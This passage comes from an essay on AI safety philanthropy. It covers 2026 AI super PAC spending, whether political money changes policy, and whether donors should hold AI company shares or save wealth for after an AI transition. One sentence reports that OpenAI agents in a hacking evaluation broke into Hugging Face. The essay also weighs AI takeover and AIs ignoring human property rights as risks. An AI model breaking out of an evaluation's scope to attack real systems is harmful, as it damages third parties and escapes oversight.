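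Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, lists $50.3M in receipts for 2025. Half came from Andreessen and Horowitz through their firm, and nearly all the rest came from the Brockmans. Many news stories give much higher totals. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) puts contributions at $125.79M by late October, but it seems to count $50M from the two investors twice, once under their own names and once under their firm's. Without the duplicate, the total is close to the $75.5M that Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) gives for the end of March.

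Public First's funding is harder to check because more of it passes through a 501(c)(4). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that this group had raised $80M, half of it from Anthropic. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* links to a report that Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections. The donations could still pay for lobbying and policy advertising, which would leave more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

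The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First supplied its own spending figure.

| Network | Midterm spending | Congressional candidates elected |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54M | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | More than $63M | 10 of 17 |

These sums are small by political standards. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, and the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network spent $166 million. Public First's $63 million is about 3% of the $1.85 billion that AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

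### Did the money win races?

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of what its money achieved, because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, reports that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. In South Carolina, the network and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8M supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First, which opposes Leading the Future, also supported several Republicans who lost as Democrats won both houses of Congress.

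The primary in New York's 12th district is the closest to a direct test of political spending. Leading the Future spent more than $8M against Alex Bores, and groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19M for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%.

Bores started far behind, so the result doesn't show that the smaller sum was more effective. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and 31% the day before the vote. The attacks had made him nationally famous, as Weigel (2025) noticed within weeks in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. They also helped to attract the $19M. Lasher had the retiring congressman's endorsement and at least $10M of support from Michael Bloomberg. Nobody can separate these effects in a single race decided by four points.

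The result may not have mattered much for policy either. According to Fortune (2026), Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores. If he does, the two sides spent $27M on a race between candidates who would vote much the same way on AI regulation.

Other winners have also been unreliable for their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2M supporting Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Public First had also run advertisements for him (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

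Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina may be the best example of money changing an election result. Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly beat a progressive challenger after a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6M to help her. Even here, we don't know how she would have done without that spending.

### What political scientists have found

These results fit the research on campaigns fairly well. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Most voters in a general election already favor a party, but the candidates in a primary all belong to the same party and many are unknown, so advertising can have a larger effect.

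The AI groups also seem to have concluded that money has more effect in primaries. Leading the Future said it concentrated on primaries because money does more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) describes an analysis by the Intercept, which found that the two networks had put $50.7M into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

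Money can also buy access. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the office was told that the supporters were donors. A meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, but it gives donors a chance to get a bill's wording changed, which outsiders rarely notice.

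Lobbying is better at stopping laws than passing them. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that most saw no change in policy over four years, and that the side with more money didn't reliably win. The lack of change favours whoever is content with the current law. A federal AI bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, as well as the president's signature.

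Public attention to AI could make donations to safety advocacy less valuable. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper found that business tends to get its way on issues the public ignores, and that its advantage shrinks when voters start to care. If fast AI progress makes voters care, safety advocates should win more often. But politicians would then be responding to voters, so an extra dollar from either side might change less.

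The election spending may also have worked as a threat. Fairshake spent more than $40M against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, partly to warn other politicians, and Leading the Future appears to have wanted to make a similar example of Bores. Many candidates criticised the industry anyway and won, but we don't know how many legislators dropped or softened bills to avoid being targeted next.

### What attention changed in 2026

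The year was a reasonable test of whether visible progress and accidents make political spending more useful. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More incidents followed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the speed of progress.

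*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports a November exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

But support for regulation came before the incidents. In a Gallup poll from September 2025, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development (quoted in Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The change in 2026 was probably in how much people cared. The exit poll doesn't show what they cared about, because its question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose over electricity bills or noise. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, but someone who votes against a data centre may have no opinion on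 whether companies should test their models for dangerous abilities.

A donor should be careful about crediting political money for what happened next, or before.

- **State laws.** California and New York both adopted safety laws for the most advanced AI models in late 2025, before the incidents and before most of the election spending. Nonprofit groups co-sponsored California's bill, so donors may have helped through them. New York's governor signed Bores's bill a month after Leading the Future named him as a target. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although Schruers's trade group had asked for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colorado went the other way and replaced its AI law with a weaker one while Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over it. Lobbying may have contributed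 too, but outsiders can't tell how much.

- **The White House accord.** On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. It followed the incidents closely, so attention probably mattered. The companies negotiated in private, and some of them or their executives were funding opposite sides of the election. There is no good way to tell whether campaign money influenced the text.

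- **The FRONTIER Act.** This House bill would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents and submit to audits. As introduced in July, it would also have stopped states from adding new duties of their own in those areas. On 19 November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Her party's victory made that easier, and AI groups paid for only a small part of that victory.

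- **Chip exports.** In November, members of both parties pushed to add limits on selling AI chips to China to the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, trace much of the momentum to a scandal involving the chief executive of Nvidia, which no donor could have planned for.

Charitable money may have mattered more than campaign money in the summer. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that AI safety donors had supported for years, published investigations of the Hugging Face attack within six weeks. Attention made their work more valuable, but nobody could have founded and staffed such groups after the attack in time to do it.

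By the start of December, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law. The new House majority was sympathetic, but its own procedures slowed it down, and some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special AI panel that might take over part of their work.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is a longer test, without super PACs. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while governments and the European Parliament were still working on the text, and negotiators greatly expanded the rules for general-purpose models. The law took effect in August 2024. The attention ChatGPT drew to AI changed the law's contents, but mainly because a bill was already under consideration.

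Despite this attention, the EU later relaxed the Act's timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and moved the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028. Technology companies had lobbied for simpler rules, but several governments also worried that Europe was falling behind economically, so lobbying alone doesn't explain the delay. The delayed duties mostly concern ordinary uses of AI, not takeover risk. Still, the timing suggests that donors can't count on one alarming summer to produce strict laws.

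### Which assets suit a political donor

For a donor who is small relative to both sides, the contest model gives a *k* of about 0.33 if both sides' spending triples in the fast world and a win is worth the same in both worlds. With the payoffs from the two-world example, the diversified portfolio does a third more good than the AI-heavy one. If a win is instead worth six times as much in the fast world, perhaps because the law would govern the transition itself, *k* is 2 and the AI-heavy portfolio does 17% more good.

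A donor can rely on the second case only so far, because the money may arrive too late. Anthropic shares locked until spring 2027 can't fund advocacy for the midterms, and if AI research is fully automated by the end of that year, they may also become available too late for the most important votes. A donor who expects automation that soon should give to advocacy early in 2027, from whatever they can sell, instead of waiting for AI shares to rise.

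If AI progress is slow, the donor has four or more elections to work with and can support people in state politics who may reach Congress in the 2030s. The donor doesn't need to hold that money in AI shares, but does need to keep it outside a foundation or donor-advised fund.

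## Holding wealth for use after the transition

The calculations so far treat money that arrives too late for safety work as worthless. But a donor who still owns AI shares after the transition might have another use for them. If humans keep control of AI and the law still recognises shares bought beforehand, those shares could be a claim on part of an enormous economy. An altruist who owned them could influence how people use its resources, perhaps for a very long time.

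Planning to spend the money after the transition would weaken the objection that lab equity pays out too late. A funder would then want to be rich in worlds where the transition went well, because the money is useful only in those worlds. This makes it a case of mission leveraging.

### Why owners could gain from automation

Economists divide national income into income from work and income from capital, meaning productive things such as factories, machines and software. In developed countries, capital's share has ranged between 20% and 40%. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why it hasn't kept rising as the rich save more. As owners accumulate equipment, each extra piece earns less, just as a third hammer is little use to a worker with two hands. Workers' time also becomes more valuable, so wages rise too.

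If machines could do every job, new machines could operate the extra hammers. Capital would then keep earning a good return however much of it there was, and its share of income would approach 100%. But if AI leaves even a few essential jobs to people, those workers would be in great demand, and wages could take a larger share of income than they do now.

Under full automation, wealth would go increasingly to whoever started rich and saved the most. Foundations could do well. American ones must spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but Trammell and Patel expect returns to be many times higher than that. If returns were 30% a year, a foundation that spent the minimum would be 87 times its original size after 20 years, while a family that spent half its returns would be 16 times as rich.

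The writer L Rudolf L argues that money will also buy results more easily. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX still far outperformed it because talent is hard to buy. If the best engineer were an AI system, anyone who could afford the chips could run copies of it. Most people, meanwhile, would lose the influence their work gives them.

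He didn't conclude that altruists should save. He wrote that he would be sad if readers took jobs in finance because of his argument, and urged them to attempt something ambitious while people could still shape the outcome. Scott Alexander takes a similar view in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, comparing getting rich in these years to trying to become the top olive merchant in classical Athens.

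### Five conditions

A donor who keeps AI shares for later use needs all of the following to be true:

- humans keep control of AI
- property rights survive the transition
- the donor's particular shares keep their claim on the new wealth
- money can buy what the donor cares about
- whoever controls the fund by then still shares the donor's aims

Write *B* for the good a saved dollar does if all five hold, and *S* for the good a dollar of safety spending does today. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the probabilities of the five conditions, each assuming that the ones above it hold, saving does more good when:

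*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *B* > *S*

The table uses invented probabilities for three funders. Its last row shows how many times as much good a saved dollar must do, if everything works out, to match a dollar spent on safety now.

| Condition | Hopeful | Middling | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Property rights survive | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| The shares keep their claim | 80% | 50% | 30% |
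| Money can buy what matters | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| The fund keeps its aims | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| All five | 36% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Prize needed | 2.8 times | 20 times | 333 times |

Even the hopeful funder, who thinks every condition is likely, loses almost two-thirds of the expected value. A funder who can't decide between the three columns shouldn't just use the middle one. Giving each column equal weight produces a 14% chance that all five conditions hold, so a saved dollar would have to do about seven times as much good as a dollar spent now. Nearly all of that 14% comes from the hopeful column, so a small chance that the hopeful view is right matters more than the exact figures in the other two columns.

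### Control and ownership

Saved wealth has no use after an AI takeover. Anthropic acknowledges this danger in its IPO prospectus, which warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Safety grants make a takeover less likely, so a donor who saves everything for later is relying on other donors to fund the work that protects those savings.

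Even if humans keep control, their property may not survive. Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* that ownership always depends on somebody's power to enforce it, and that a far more powerful AI would have no reason to respect entries in a government database. Several AI systems might agree to respect one another's property without including humans. He adds that even an AI that cared about everyone would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took charge.

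Alexander replied to Lermen that there is a possibility between those two. Companies train AI systems to follow written specifications, and a future specification might still require them to serve users, obey the law and defer to a corporate board. The politicians and executives in charge would mostly be rich people who benefit from the existing order, and nobody would have time to design a new one. Money could then remain valuable by default.

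Critics questioned whether training of this kind would still work on a superintelligent system. Another participant pointed out that big changes in technology often let a new elite replace the old one. Alexander's reply shows that property could survive, but he defended this as one scenario among many.

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz makes a different objection to Trammell and Patel's essay. He finds it odd that they expect charitable trusts to accumulate capital but leave out the AI systems. If the most patient savers end up owning almost everything, an AI system that could own property and had no living expenses would be hard to out-save.

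Governments could also take the money by ordinary legal means. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, which Mowshowitz describes as the nice version of not respecting private property, but they think it would be hard to collect. An investor who sends all new investment abroad needs about a decade to have twice as much there as at home when returns are 5% a year, but at most a year when returns are 100%. A national tax would drive capital away quickly, so governments would have to agree on an international one.

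People are already working on how to share the gains from AI. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) classify the main proposals for universal redistribution. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticizes a scenario in which wealth from before AGI becomes permanent rights over the resources of space. A tax threatens a donor less than confiscation does, since a 50% tax would still leave half the money. But the case for taxing gains from AI shares gets stronger as those gains grow.

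### What past upheavals suggest

History has examples of property surviving upheavals and of owners losing everything.

| Event | What happened to owners |
|---|---|
| Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, 1519–21 | Conquerors with better weapons took their gold. |
| French Revolution, from 1789 | The state confiscated church land and the estates of nobles who fled. Many noble families kept or regained land, and the restored monarchy voted compensation in 1825. |
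| Industrialisation in nineteenth-century Britain | Landowners kept their estates, but industrial fortunes overtook many of them. |
| Russian Revolution, 1917 | The new government nationalised land, banks and industry without compensation and refused to pay the old regime's debts. |
| West Germany after the Second World War | The 1948 currency reform wiped out more than 90% of most cash savings. Shareholders generally kept their shares but later paid a levy spread over decades. |

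The British case is the most encouraging for owners. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) uses early industrial countries to argue that liberal institutions can survive AI too. Marx was right that industry was pushing wages down and concentrating wealth, but wrong that this would end in crisis. Property rights and freedom of contract helped industry grow, and democratic government helped prevent the worst outcomes.

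This is good evidence that institutions can survive a huge change in technology. But industrial states needed healthy, educated workers, and workers could strike. L Rudolf L thinks this is a large part of why governments came to treat their citizens well. Full automation would remove that reason. Trammell and Patel answer that even without jobs, people can have power because of the damage they could do. That might let ordinary people keep political influence, but it gives little assurance of stability to a foundation with a large shareholding.

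In the German case, someone with savings in a bank lost almost everything, while someone equally wealthy who held shares in a factory did not. A funder who expects property rights to survive the transition still has to consider which kinds of property will keep their value.

Owners can also lose their wealth without violence. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes a hypothetical in which some nobles make the law and the kingdom's finances so complicated that the other nobles lose their wealth through due process. AI systems could do the same to human shareholders if they write contracts better than any human lawyer.

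These cases show how ownership can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often it will. They are a handful of famous events, and in all of them the winners were humans who still needed other people to work for them.

### Whether the shares keep their claim

OpenAI's history shows how quickly the terms of a claim can change. In an early notice, OpenAI advised investors in its for-profit business to think of their investment as a donation, since it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". When it created that business in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The doubtful funder in the table needs a prize of 333 times, so growth in those shares alone would not have been enough.

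Some stakes had stricter conditions. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the terms for a linked company in which staff held stakes. Members couldn't transfer their stakes without the company's consent. The company could force members to withdraw if they stopped working for OpenAI, and those who withdrew lost their entire stake if they didn't sign a release of legal claims within 60 days.

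OpenAI then removed the cap. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes Sam Altman's explanation that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders have owned the same ordinary stock since October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation had 26% at that point and will get significantly more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Removing the cap helped investors, but a company that can remove a cap after six years might also accept a new one, especially if a government demanded it during the transition.

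Anthropic's public shareholders have an ordinary economic claim but little control. The company's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the board must weigh the company's mission against shareholders' interests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports a warning to investors that Anthropic might delay or abandon opportunities for this reason. The prospectus also lists AI-specific taxes as a risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

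A company that puts safety ahead of profit makes it more likely that humans keep control, which is reassuring for an AI safety donor. But its shares are also less likely to pay out in full. If Anthropic decided during the transition that most of its wealth should go to the public, outside shareholders would have few ways to stop it.

Dilution is a slower danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand in October. Revenue may cover the rest. If the company instead issued 5% more shares every year for 20 years, a holder who bought none of them would keep 38% of their original stake. This harms the holder if the people in control sell the new shares too cheaply or give them to themselves, but not if new investors pay a fair price, since the company gets their money.

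The companies that gain most from full automation may not exist yet. Trammell and Patel expect the fastest growth to come from start-ups built around AI, which stay private while they grow and let in only large investors. The share of American corporate capital in private firms has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They advise people who aren't already among the richest to take unusually large risks, and admit that most who try this will go bust.

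### What the money could buy

Extra wealth would soon stop making its owner more comfortable. Someone who owned two planets would live about as well as someone who owned one. An altruist might still want more, because another galaxy could support many more good lives, which is why discussions of saving for after the transition often turn to buying galaxies.

According to one rough estimate from an online discussion, between $250 and $25,000 invested in the stock market today would eventually buy an average galaxy. All the world's assets are worth about $500 trillion, and about 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way are within reach. If those galaxies were together worth as much as today's assets, each would cost $25,000. They might be much cheaper, because many people will care more about Earth than about places billions of light years away. At $250 to $25,000 per galaxy, a millionth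 of the reachable universe, or 20,000 galaxies, would cost between $5M and $500M.

The lower figure comes from politics. If the galaxies sold for less than about 1% of the world's wealth, some later government would probably call the sale unfair and cancel it. This is a serious problem for the plan, because a donor needs a very large prize to make up for the five conditions, and a bigger bargain is more likely to be cancelled.

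Space resources may never be sold. *How to make the future better* discusses banning ownership of some of them outright, or requiring several countries to approve each claim. Distance would also make ownership harder to enforce. On Earth, a government can punish people who break contracts. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) explores using superintelligent surveillance to enforce contracts in space, because settlements there could otherwise end up in anarchy. Without some such enforcer, whoever reached a galaxy first could ignore who owned it.

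Donors who wait would also face strong competition. Only a few billion dollars are devoted to influencing how AI develops, but nearly all the world's wealth would still exist after the transition. One participant in a debate over L Rudolf L's essay replied that most of this wealth wouldn't be used to compete for the same things. People spend less than 3% of their income on broadly altruistic causes, so altruists might trade their share of Earth for a much larger share of distant space. He guessed that this could multiply a donor's influence at least tenfold.

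### Whether the fund keeps its aims

A fund that lasts for centuries will probably be run by people or AI systems its founder never met. If it has a 1% chance each year of abandoning its original purpose, it has a 37% chance of keeping that purpose for a century and almost no chance of keeping it for a thousand years.

Trammell and Patel expect owners to restrict their successors, using trusts that limit spending or AI trustees that can commit to a policy more reliably than people can. That would protect a fund against careless heirs, but it would also stop the fund from correcting its founder's mistakes at a time when people may be learning a great deal about ethics and about which beings can suffer. A founder could set a broad aim and leave the details open, but successors could more easily distort a broad aim.

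### Compared with safety grants now

Stein-Perlman thinks AI safety grants now do more good than buying distant galaxies, even if the donor's investments grow a hundredfold, on average, as a share of the world's wealth. But he thinks buying galaxies could become competitive as safety spending increases, and that altruists may have nothing else to buy after an intelligence explosion. He was summarising work in progress with a collaborator.

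In the discussion of galaxy prices, one participant put the cost of a millionth of the reachable universe at $20M and thought that some donations today do 100 times as much good per dollar. If owning a millionth of the universe is as valuable as a millionth more chance of a good future, then $2B of well-chosen safety grants could cut the risk of losing that future by one percentage point. The participant who expected altruists to trade for distant space guessed that the same reduction would take an extra $10B, and still thought giving now was about 100 times better.

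These comparisons leave out that somebody else would probably own the galaxies if the donor didn't. The donor therefore adds only the difference in value between their own use of the galaxies and the other owner's. A reader of one of Dickens's models similarly argued that a donor's leftover money hardly matters if a good transition will produce a vast and valuable future anyway.

The size of that difference depends on *v*, the value of a future without AI takeover (the best achievable is 1). Cutting takeover risk by a small amount *r* adds *r* × *v*. Owning a small share *s* of the resources and using it perfectly adds at most *s* × (1 − *v*). If a dollar buys 100 times as much *r* as *s*, safety grants do this many times as much good:

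100 × *v* / (1 − *v*)

The answer is 38 with Taylor's estimate for 2035, where *v* is 0.275, but only 7 with MacAskill's, where *v* is 0.068. So people who expect humanity to do less good with the future have more reason to want to own part of it themselves. However, the formula overstates the case for saving, because much of this pessimism is about dictators and bad values in power, and donors are unlikely to keep their galaxies in those futures. If the factor of 100 doesn't already allow for the five conditions, adjusting for them at the middling probabilities would multiply both answers by 20.

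Additional safety grants would also be worth less as donors spent more. Stein-Perlman guesses that each doubling of yearly spending halves the value of another dollar. If so, closing a gap of 100 would mean raising spending from $1B a year to $100B. Closing a gap of 7 would take about $7B a year, which donors could reach if they had to spend $16B in two years, or $8B a year. These figures are very rough, but they show why leftover money matters most to a funder who expects a fast transition and a field that can't absorb much funding.

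### What this does to the choice of shares

In the fast world, when only half of the AI-heavy portfolio's money arrived in time, that portfolio averaged 275 units of good, compared with 400 for the diversified portfolio. If each late dollar did a hundredth as much good as a timely one, the AI-heavy average would rise to 277. Late dollars would have to do 56% as much good as timely ones for the AI-heavy portfolio to match the diversified one, so a small later use for the money doesn't make up for the delay.

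If a funder saves *only* for use after the transition, the fund's value depends on its share of the world's wealth, since others will be bidding for the same things. Suppose the diversified portfolio grows at the same rate as the world's wealth, so its share stays constant. With the payoffs from the two-world example, the AI-heavy portfolio ends up with 1.5 times that share in the fast world and half of it in the slow one. If both worlds are equally likely and equally safe, neither portfolio is better.

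Now suppose takeover risk is 40% in the fast world and 5% in the slow one. The diversified portfolio then has 13% more expected wealth that humans are still around to use. So a high takeover risk in the fast world is a reason for someone saving for after the transition to hold fewer AI shares, even though it can be a reason for a safety donor to hold them.

Property rights could reverse this. If Alexander is right that a fast transition leaves no time to replace the existing order, shares bought beforehand may be safer than in a slow transition, which gives governments years to agree on a tax. If property has a 60% chance of surviving a fast transition and a 30% chance of surviving a slow one, the AI-heavy portfolio comes out 6% ahead.

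Part of Tallinn's Anthropic stake may stay locked until late 2027, so he could end up holding that wealth through an early transition without choosing to. Any later use would be a bonus, since he could not have spent the locked part sooner. A foundation that can sell its shares today would have to turn down safety grants to keep wealth for later. On the estimates above, it should do that only once those grants have become many times worse than they are now.

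## Allowing for what other funders already own

A donor who owns no AI shares can still benefit from them if other donors own a lot of them and fund the same work. Suppose a foundation pays for research that Anthropic's founders also want to support. If AI progress is fast, the founders get richer and can fund the best projects themselves, so the foundation's extra dollar goes to a weaker project. If progress is slow and AI shares fall, the founders have less to give and the foundation's dollar matters more.

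A donor too small to change total funding should look at the combined holdings of everyone who will fund the same work. If those holdings are already heavily invested in AI shares, the donor may do more good by owning something else, even if it thinks worlds with fast AI progress matter more.

### Who holds what

Anthropic's seven founders own about 1.69 billion shares between them (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The 80% they have pledged to give away was worth $79B at the last private price, $112B at the listing price, and about $118B at the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

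Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company it owns outright. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The baseline is reportedly the $83 listing price. If the shares reached $124.50 and the board added the full 2%, the fund would be worth 2.1 times as much as at the listing price, so it gains more from fast progress than an ordinary shareholder does.

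About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share-donation programme, Canelakes reports. For each share pledged, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if the employee is newer. At $95 a share, the pledges were worth about $23B and the matching shares $53B.

The OpenAI Foundation owns the largest stake, which OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* valued at about $130B when the company restructured in October 2025. By the end of that year the stake was worth $167B, including $27B of rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made the foundation the largest US charity, according to the Slashdot headline *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

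Investors have since valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI has sold a lot of new shares in 2026, which probably reduced the foundation's stake from 26% to about 22%. A 22% stake would be worth $275B, compared with $325B for 26%.

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Coefficient Giving's biggest donors through their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz was worth roughly $10B in March, judging by a comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The couple invested early in Anthropic but moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to the Associated Press.

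| Holder | Approximate value | How firm is the commitment? | When could it become grants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders (80% pledges) | $118B | Voluntary and revocable | Some from May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic's employees, with the company's match | $70B | Firmer, under a formal donation plan | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74B | The company has contributed the shares but controls their use | No timetable |
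| OpenAI Foundation | $275–325B | A charity owns the stake and has promised $25B of spending | Slowly, while OpenAI remains private |
| Jaan Tallinn | $16B | His own stated policy | Part may stay locked until November 2027 |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | $10B, plus the Anthropic stake | A long record of giving | Probably the soonest |

These holdings total about $560–610B, but very little of that is both firmly committed and ready to spend. The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41M in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. In March 2026, OpenAI said the foundation expected to invest at least $1B over the following year in four areas, including AI resilience. Fortune (2026) noted that the $25B promise, which covers AI resilience and curing diseases, came without a time frame.

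### How much could reach AI safety

Published guesses about how much will be donated differ enormously. In an early online discussion, one participant expected Anthropic's employees to donate $250M to $1B in total. Others thought this far too low, given the company's donation match and the founders' pledges. In March 2026, Transformer put the founders' pledges alone at $37.8B. Early that year, Stein-Perlman estimated almost $100B for AI safety. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, calculated that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37B *a year* of intended giving to all causes.

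The estimates vary partly because Anthropic's value has changed so quickly. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) puts it at $61.5B in March 2025, $380B in February 2026 and $965B in May. It was about $1.5 trillion at the listing. An estimate made in February could now be too low by a factor of more than three, even if it was right about who would give and to what.

Many of the larger figures also include money for other causes. Dario Amodei presented the founders' pledge in an essay where he worried about extreme concentration of wealth. Anthropic does its safety research inside the company, and it suggests that the Public Benefit Fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or directly pay particular groups of people, its main example being workers who lose out because of AI. But many early employees have ties to effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky,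 who works at Anthropic, has written that its staff could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

Donors may also fail to follow through. Billionaires have been signing a similar public promise, the Giving Pledge, since 2010, and Allardice and Goldberg (2026) call its results underwhelming in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*. Both run organisations that would gain from faster giving, but they also advise such donors.

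The percentages in this table are guesses about how much of each holding will eventually pay for AI safety, at current prices.

| Holder | Value | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $118B | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Employees and match | $70B | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74B | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $300B | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| Tallinn | $16B | 50% | 80% | 90% |
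| Moskovitz and Tuna | $10B | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Reaches AI safety | | $24B | $71B | $165B |

The founders account for more of the range than anyone else. If they gave half of their pledged money to AI safety instead of a twentieth, the total would rise by $53B, about 29 times what Manifund expects all AI safety funders to give in 2026.

### The combined-portfolio rule

Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase in total safety money does the same amount of good however large the total is. That amount can still differ between worlds, because one world may have more risk to reduce or a better future to protect. Call it the world's importance, *I*, and write *M* for all the safety money available in that world. One more dollar is a smaller percentage of a larger total, so its impact is proportional to:

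*V* = *I* / *M*

The fast-to-slow ratio of impact per dollar is then:

*k* = (*I*_fast / *I*_slow) ÷ (*M*_fast / *M*_slow)

A tilt towards AI shares is worthwhile only if *k* is above 1, meaning that fast worlds exceed slow ones by a larger factor in importance than in safety funding.

Suppose other donors have $150B for AI safety in the fast world and $30B in the slow one (these totals are invented). The AI-heavy portfolio then does more good than the diversified one only if the fast world is more than five times as important as the slow one. If it is three times as important, *k* is 0.6, and with the payoffs from the two-world example the AI-heavy portfolio does 12.5% less good. If it is eight times as important, *k* is 1.6 and the AI-heavy portfolio does about 12% more good.

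A ratio of five is somewhat high, but not absurd. In the middle estimate above, $67B of the $71B depends on the value of AI companies. If those companies double in value in the fast world and lose half their value in the slow one, the totals become $138B and $38B, and the fast world has to be 3.7 times as important.

Other funders' existing holdings weaken one of the main arguments that safety funding is worth more when AI progress is fast, which is that hardly anyone will have had time to work on safety. Cotton-Barratt's estimates assumed that a later transition would receive more total work. But if AI fortunes grow fast enough, an early transition could have far more money than a late one, although the money may buy less research because people and time are scarce.

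The totals should include everyone who pays for the same work, not just wealthy donors. If governments and new donors would add $70B in the slow world and nothing in the fast one, the totals would be $150B in the fast world and $100B in the slow one. Fast worlds would then have to be only 1.5 times as important for an extra dollar to be worth as much there.

The rule also depends on logarithmic returns. If returns follow the S-shaped curve and the field is still on the flat early part, a small donor's dollar can achieve more when other funders have a lot to spend, because their money moves the field towards the steep part.

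### The penalty for owning what other donors own

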